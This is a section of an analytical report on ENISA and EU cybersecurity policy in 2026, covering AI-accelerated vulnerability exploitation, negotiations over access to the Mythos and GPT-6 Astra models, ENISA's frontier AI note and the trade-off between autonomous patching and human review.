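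### Lepassaar's own list of causes

After the remark about phishing, Lepassaar spent much of the podcast on reasons for Europe's weakness that have little to do with AI. He told Eastern Frontline that neither the internet nor the digital economy was built for security, and that Europe's products now run on the software he called crappy. More than 40,000 new vulnerabilities went into the public register in a year. Most don't matter, and he compared them to holes in a garden fence too small for anything to get through. But a hole big enough for a dog has to be mended, he said, because the dog might be carrying a bomb.

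Supply chains make the repairs harder, because a transport company that secures its own systems can still be exposed through a contractor that has not. "We never have enough money and we never have enough time," Lepassaar said. He put Europe's shortage of skilled cybersecurity workers at about 300,000. Hospitals and railways therefore buy security software instead of hiring people, and some of that software is not trustworthy.

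AI did not cause any of this, but it may be making attackers faster. Lepassaar said that attackers used to need 30 days to work out how to exploit a vulnerability and now need one or two, while organisations take months to install the patch. (In January he gave the earlier figure as two months, so these numbers are rough.) Suppose a bank takes 90 days to patch. It is exposed for 60 days to the slower attackers and for 89 days to attackers who need a single day, which is a serious increase. If the bank halved its patching time to 45 days, however, it would be exposed to the fast attackers for only 44 days, less than the original 60. In this example, slow patching adds more exposure than faster attackers do, and it results from the shortages Lepassaar listed.

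Exploited vulnerabilities also seem to be more dangerous than phishing. Boutemeur and colleagues found that nearly 70% of cases involving an exploited vulnerability ended in an intrusion, compared with 27% of phishing cases. Part of the gap may be due to reporting, because people report phishing emails that did no harm but often notice an exploited flaw only after the break-in. But seven of the nine significant incidents that CERT-EU handled in 2025 also began with an exploited vulnerability. Lepassaar's AI statistic was about phishing, and he did not mention AI when he described exploited vulnerabilities, which more often lead to a break-in.

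The third version of the claim, that attackers need less skill, also has a rival explanation, which is that criminals can rent ready-made phishing kits. One service, Darcula, automatically copies the login pages of well-known brands and has imitated more than 200 organisations for customers who attacked people in over a hundred countries. Boutemeur and colleagues attribute the kits' ease of use to cloned pages and templates. A beginner could do a lot of harm with one of these kits without using a chatbot.

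The best argument that AI does more than aggravate existing threats is that it makes attacks cheaper. Jack Chapman, who runs threat research at KnowBe4, argues that rented criminal services and AI have together cut costs so much that gangs can carry on even though fewer victims pay ransoms. If an attack costs almost nothing, it becomes worth trying on people who used to be too poor or obscure to bother with, so AI would create new victims as well as slightly improve existing attacks. Chapman's company profits from alarm about this, but the economic reasoning is sound.

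AI would also be a separate cause if it found vulnerabilities that nobody else knew about, because no patch would exist and patching faster would not help. Lepassaar, speaking shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, did not raise this possibility. His advice to the audience, which was good but not specific to AI, was to stop whenever a caller pressures them to hand over a PIN code, to use a second means of identification besides a password, and to keep backups.

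### The reports of late 2026

By July ENISA was writing about "machine-speed threats". The September Threat Landscape was more restrained, partly because it covers only the calendar year 2025 and so cannot show what attackers did with the models of 2026. In it, ENISA notes the "continued integration" of AI into the work of criminals, state-linked groups and those who spread disinformation. In *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, the press release for the report, Lepassaar again discusses how threats interconnect and does not mention AI. On AI, ENISA says in the release only that attackers will probably use emerging models more.

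Comparing this report with the previous one provides no evidence that AI has increased phishing or the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Phishing goes from about 60% to 77.8%, and exploited vulnerabilities from 21.3% to 60.4%. The old figures were shares of a single total, but the new ones cannot be, because they add up to more than 100%. The periods the two reports cover also overlap by six months.

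ENISA's broader assessment, its two-yearly report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union, followed on 10 November and covers 2025 and 2026. According to Kitson's summary in *European cyber security watchdog* (2026), the report says attackers use AI to write persuasive phishing messages, fake voices and video, set up fraudulent websites, find vulnerabilities faster and develop malware. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026) goes further in its headline by presenting these uses as a single process. "Industrialising" suggests both that attacks are more numerous and that they take less skill. The headline also attributes the shrinking time for exploitation to AI, which Lepassaar had not done when he described it in January and March.

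According to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*, the report still treats ideology rather than AI as the chief reason for cyber incidents in the EU, with AI acting as a multiplier. That agrees with most of what Lepassaar had said in the spring. As a multiplier, AI worsens the existing threat from hostile states, activists, thieves and a great deal of bad software.

EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) reports that the EU's threat level "remains" substantial, while the member states' average cybersecurity score has risen to 71.53 out of 100. Lepassaar's figure in March was 62.65. If AI has industrialised attacks, the threat level might have been expected to rise. Better defences may have offset some of the increase in attacks, if both scores come from the same index. The one-word rating may also be too coarse to show a change,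 or most of the harm from the 2026 models may not yet appear in ENISA's data.

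## AI as a tool for defenders, and who gets access to it

The same models could also reduce the harm. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's payment software can help a thief break in, but if the bank runs the model first, it learns what to repair. Defenders need that head start because a thief needs only one flaw that works, while the bank has to find the flaw, write or obtain a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing and install it on every machine. When a model's maker decides who may use it, only the defenders it has approved get a head start.

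Before 2026, ENISA's leaders said little about how AI could help defenders, apart from Purser's tool for analysts and the call for test beds that Mangin reported. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to a small group of vetted organisations, which did not include ENISA.

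### The hearing of 6 May

The European Parliament's internal market committee debated Mythos and similar models on 6 May 2026. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because of the short notice, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that the Renew Europe and Left groups regretted the company's absence.

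The MEPs' complaints varied more than that headline suggests. Anna Stürgkh, an Austrian liberal, warned of large-scale attacks on hospitals and banks and wanted "clear rules". Leila Chaibi of The Left doubted that EU law could cope with similarly powerful open-source models, which she thought might arrive within six to twelve months, some of them from China. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, asked whether the EU had the money and skills to build models to protect itself. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, said that most of the risk came from old software and asked the Commission to help companies get rid of it.

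Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, replied that the existing framework was "designed to be future-proof" and now needed proper implementation. She conceded that the revision of the Cybersecurity Act might reveal gaps. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, pointed to the enforcement powers her office would gain on 2 August. She confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access.

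Spanou's defence has a timing problem. The Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of digital products to build in security and fix flaws, does not fully apply until December 2027, at least half a year after Chaibi expected the open models. LaCasse adds that only 21 of the 27 member states had passed a law to implement NIS2, the successor to the NIS Directive.

De Vries, speaking for ENISA, said that "difficult times lie ahead" and that many organisations would face more attacks and more software and hardware problems than they do today. But he said frontier AI was "not security's doomsday". He expected "a pain situation for a few years", after which the technology would help everyone. He argued that being without Mythos was not an immediate disaster, because companies were already repairing their own flaws with less sophisticated models.

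This forecast is more hopeful than Lepassaar's "losing massively" in January, and there is a reasonable argument for it. If developers use AI to check code before release and to fix the backlog of old flaws, attackers will have fewer flaws to find. In the meantime, flaws are found faster than people can repair them. But De Vries gave no basis for "a few years", and the old systems he described as a challenge may never get patches because their makers no longer support them.

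### From offer to access

OpenAI made an offer sooner, in the week after the hearing. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks with Brussels, wrote to the Commission offering a new model with similar capabilities. In May, thirty MEPs from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen asking for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission it would let the agency join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

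In early June the two sides were still discussing how ENISA could use the model securely, and an ENISA source said that access had "not yet been confirmed", according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On 12 June the US government ordered the suspension of all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, and the Commission had to negotiate with the White House as well as the company. The US government lifted the order on 30 June, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says that Mythos 5 then remained available only to approved US organisations.

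ENISA almost certainly could not use Anthropic's Mythos model in July, though sources disagree. On 7 July Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, wrote that the agency had "gained restricted access" through Glasswing. But on 1 July the Commission had said that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission was a party to the talks and had no obvious reason to understate their success. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier announced only on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was "now testing it", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Bertuzzi probably counted the offer as access.

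Regnier added that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, so the agency waited about a week for it, compared with five months for Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because its talks with Brussels had begun in May and the American order delayed Anthropic by more than two weeks.

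ENISA does not regulate AI models and got Mythos by agreement, although The Next Web also presents the tests as an early example of the AI Act at work, with a regulator examining a model for itself. Techzine reports that the agency is allowed to use the model only for defence and does not have the newer version, Mythos 5.1. Its lack of regulatory power may have helped it get access. Bertuzzi notes that the leading laboratories have preferred to have Britain's AI Security Institute evaluate their models, and that institute cannot regulate them either.

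The Commission made most of the public statements about Mythos and Astra, but Lepassaar himself spoke about the Chinese models. On 7 October he told Politico that ENISA was testing "a couple" of them, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, was also testing Chinese models on its own secure computers. By 7 October ENISA also had access to models from Google.

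Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. No government can switch off a copy once ENISA has it, which makes such models attractive after the events of June. But criminals can download the model on the same day, so it gives defenders no head start.

### The July note

ENISA set out its own view in a note on frontier AI published on 7 July. It wrote the note between 4 May and mid-June, before it could use Mythos, so the note relies on other people's findings. Several of its most striking figures come from security vendors.

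ENISA expects that open-weight models may match the frontier models within 9 to 12 months, or between March and June 2027. It cites a blog post by the security company AISLE, whose co-founder Jaya Baloo was later a guest on the first episode of ENISA's podcast. ENISA also says that skilled experts can already achieve comparable results with existing models. If so, Europe lost less by waiting for Mythos than the MEPs feared, but well-staffed criminal groups could also achieve such results before 2027.

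The note warns that attackers may have a working exploit before a patch exists, citing another company blog, by Suzu Labs. It also cites a finding by Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor, that in 75% of breaches the victim's own logs contained signs of the attack that nobody acted on. Citing a trade news article about industry research, it adds that attackers can exploit a new flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement and that the median time from break-in to data theft has fallen to 72 minutes.

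The most dramatic number has no published source. An "industry representative" told ENISA that in the first quarter of 2025, about 80 of their organisation's vulnerabilities received a CVE number, the identifier used in the public register of flaws. That rose to close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day with frontier AI tools.

At the last figure, 500 a day, one organisation would register about 45,000 flaws in a quarter, more than the whole public register gained in a year by Lepassaar's count. Either that rate lasted only briefly, or the figure is a count of flaws that the tools had reported but nobody had yet registered. The rise from 80 to 500 a quarter is more plausible and is still a sixfold increase.

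ENISA concludes that dealing with flaws is now harder than finding them. People have to check the reports, decide which flaws to repair first, and make sure that AI-written patches do not introduce new ones. In January 2026, curl, a widely used open-source tool, closed its vulnerability reporting programme because its maintainers could not keep up with the volume and noise. According to ENISA, the quality of AI-generated reports has since improved a good deal. That helps maintainers less than one might expect, because they have to act on good reports instead of discarding them.

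The note also departs from Lepassaar's view in the spring that most vulnerabilities don't matter. ENISA now warns that nobody can treat low-risk flaws as harmless, because an attacker can chain several of them into a working attack, and it quotes CERT-EU on how good the latest models are at this. It still recommends scoring systems to help organisations decide which flaws to repair first, since they can't repair everything, but scoring each flaw separately can miss a dangerous combination.

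ENISA considers getting permission the slowest step. In many large organisations, a committee must approve any change to an important system, and it cannot authorise a countermeasure in the few minutes available. ENISA calls this the "Authority Gap". The agency wants defenders to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes on average.

### Automatic patches and human review

ENISA concludes from this that providers of critical services may be "forced to use autonomous patching" because "organisational approval is simply too slow". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its advice. ENISA also wants "human review firmly in the loop" when AI helps to handle incidents, and it tells national authorities to favour security tools that leave decisions to people.

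Suppose the maker of the bank's payment software announces a flaw and releases a patch at 2.00 on a Friday morning. If the bank's systems install the patch at once, the flaw is gone before anyone can use it, but a mistake in the patch may stop card payments that morning. If the bank waits for its committee to meet at ten, an attacker working at the speed feared in the note can be inside by 2.15 and have the customers' records by 3.27.

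ENISA says that organisations will have to weigh the risk of a bad update against the "near-certainty of an AI-driven breach". Installing a patch without testing it can be worthwhile even when a breach is far less likely than that. If a morning without card payments costs the bank €1 million and one patch in fifty goes wrong, installing the patch untested costs €20,000 on average. If a breach costs €20 million, that is worth doing when the chance of a breach before ten o'clock is greater than one in a thousand.

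Automatic patching may be harder to justify in a hospital, where a faulty patch that shuts down the systems doctors rely on can do as much harm as an attack. If the harm is equal and the patch failure rate is the same one in fifty, automatic patching is worthwhile only when the chance of a breach exceeds one in fifty, which is probably not the case for most flaws on most days.

Two of the note's warnings also count against automatic patching. If attackers have the exploit before the patch exists, even an instant update may come too late. ENISA also warns that attackers can get in through trusted software updates, and a bank that installs every update without checking it would let them in faster.

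A human reviewer who has to approve hundreds of actions a night, with a few minutes for each, will soon approve them all without judging them, and the review will only slow the bank down.

ENISA's demands for speed and human review are easier to reconcile if people decide in advance what software may do alone. The bank could let software disconnect a suspicious server from the network at any hour, since an engineer can reconnect it later, and patch the public website without approval. For the payment system, the bank could require a named person's approval and keep that person on call. ENISA may have had a division like this in mind, because its demand for speed is mostly about patches and its demand for review is mostly about incidents. But it does not specify which decisions a machine may make alone, which operators need to know.

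The European Commission's IT department plans to use automated AI defences against high-risk attacks, according to a document described in *European Commission plans to use AI to respond faster to cyberattacks* (Stanciuc, 2026). If these defences can change systems without human approval, they will need the tight limits that Lepassaar recommended for AI agents when he spoke to ERR, as Daily Baltic reported.

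### What the Action Plan asks of ENISA

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on the same day as ENISA's note, gives ENISA a good deal of work. The plan has no legal force, as The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes, and Virkkunen said no new legislation would accompany it.

By the end of 2026, ENISA is due to help the Commission write a "Blueprint" for access to models with advanced cyber skills. The Blueprint is to set out which European organisations should get access and on what security conditions. By the same date, ENISA is due to build a testing platform with the JRC, where operators of energy, health or financial systems can try AI tools on simulated networks. It is also due to start a pilot campaign by then to match important open-source projects with sponsors who can provide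 staff or AI tools. From the third quarter, it is due to issue guidance on AI-powered threats and the safe use of AI in defence, and to help Europe's handling of vulnerabilities, including ENISA's own database, keep pace with AI.

The Blueprint will be voluntary for the companies that make the models. It might have shortened the negotiations with Anthropic over terms, but it could not have overridden the US government's order. The Commission recognises this problem and wants the Blueprint to include contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access. It also mentions buying access jointly, though a joint contract would not protect against an export ban. Downloading a model would, which may be one reason to test the Chinese models.

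The platform will not solve the access problem either, because participants must bring their own access to the models and pay their own costs. Small manufacturers might still be unable to afford AI testing tools, as ENISA had warned in its note.

The clearest results so far are the note, which ENISA intends to align with the plan, and the tests of American and Chinese models. The platform was still under construction in October. The Blueprint does not seem to have appeared by early December, although its deadline is still a few weeks away.

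### ENISA's rules for itself

ENISA adopted a policy on its own use of AI in April 2026 and published a version of it in June. The policy allows staff to use AI for research and learning, simple office tasks, editorial help with public and internal documents, gathering and analysing public data, and writing and testing code. Any other use needs a separate request. In principle, the agency will not use systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

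Each permission has conditions. Staff may not use AI to draft significant portions of a public document or as the only method of analysing data. They must acknowledge their use of AI, keep the prompts where possible, and never copy the output directly into a publication or an email. A person must check every public report before publication, including its "references and footnotes". The faulty references of 2025 surely influenced that requirement.

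The six uses do not include searching other organisations' software for flaws or responding to attacks. The tests of Mythos and Astra presumably have their own authorisation. The policy also forbids staff to enter classified information into any AI tool, and allows them to enter other sensitive information only into models that the Commission runs internally, so they could not paste a confidential incident report into Mythos. In July ENISA proposed that Europe's incident reports and malware samples, suitably anonymised and protected, could train European defensive AI and serve as "leverage in procurement negotiations" with the companies that sell it.
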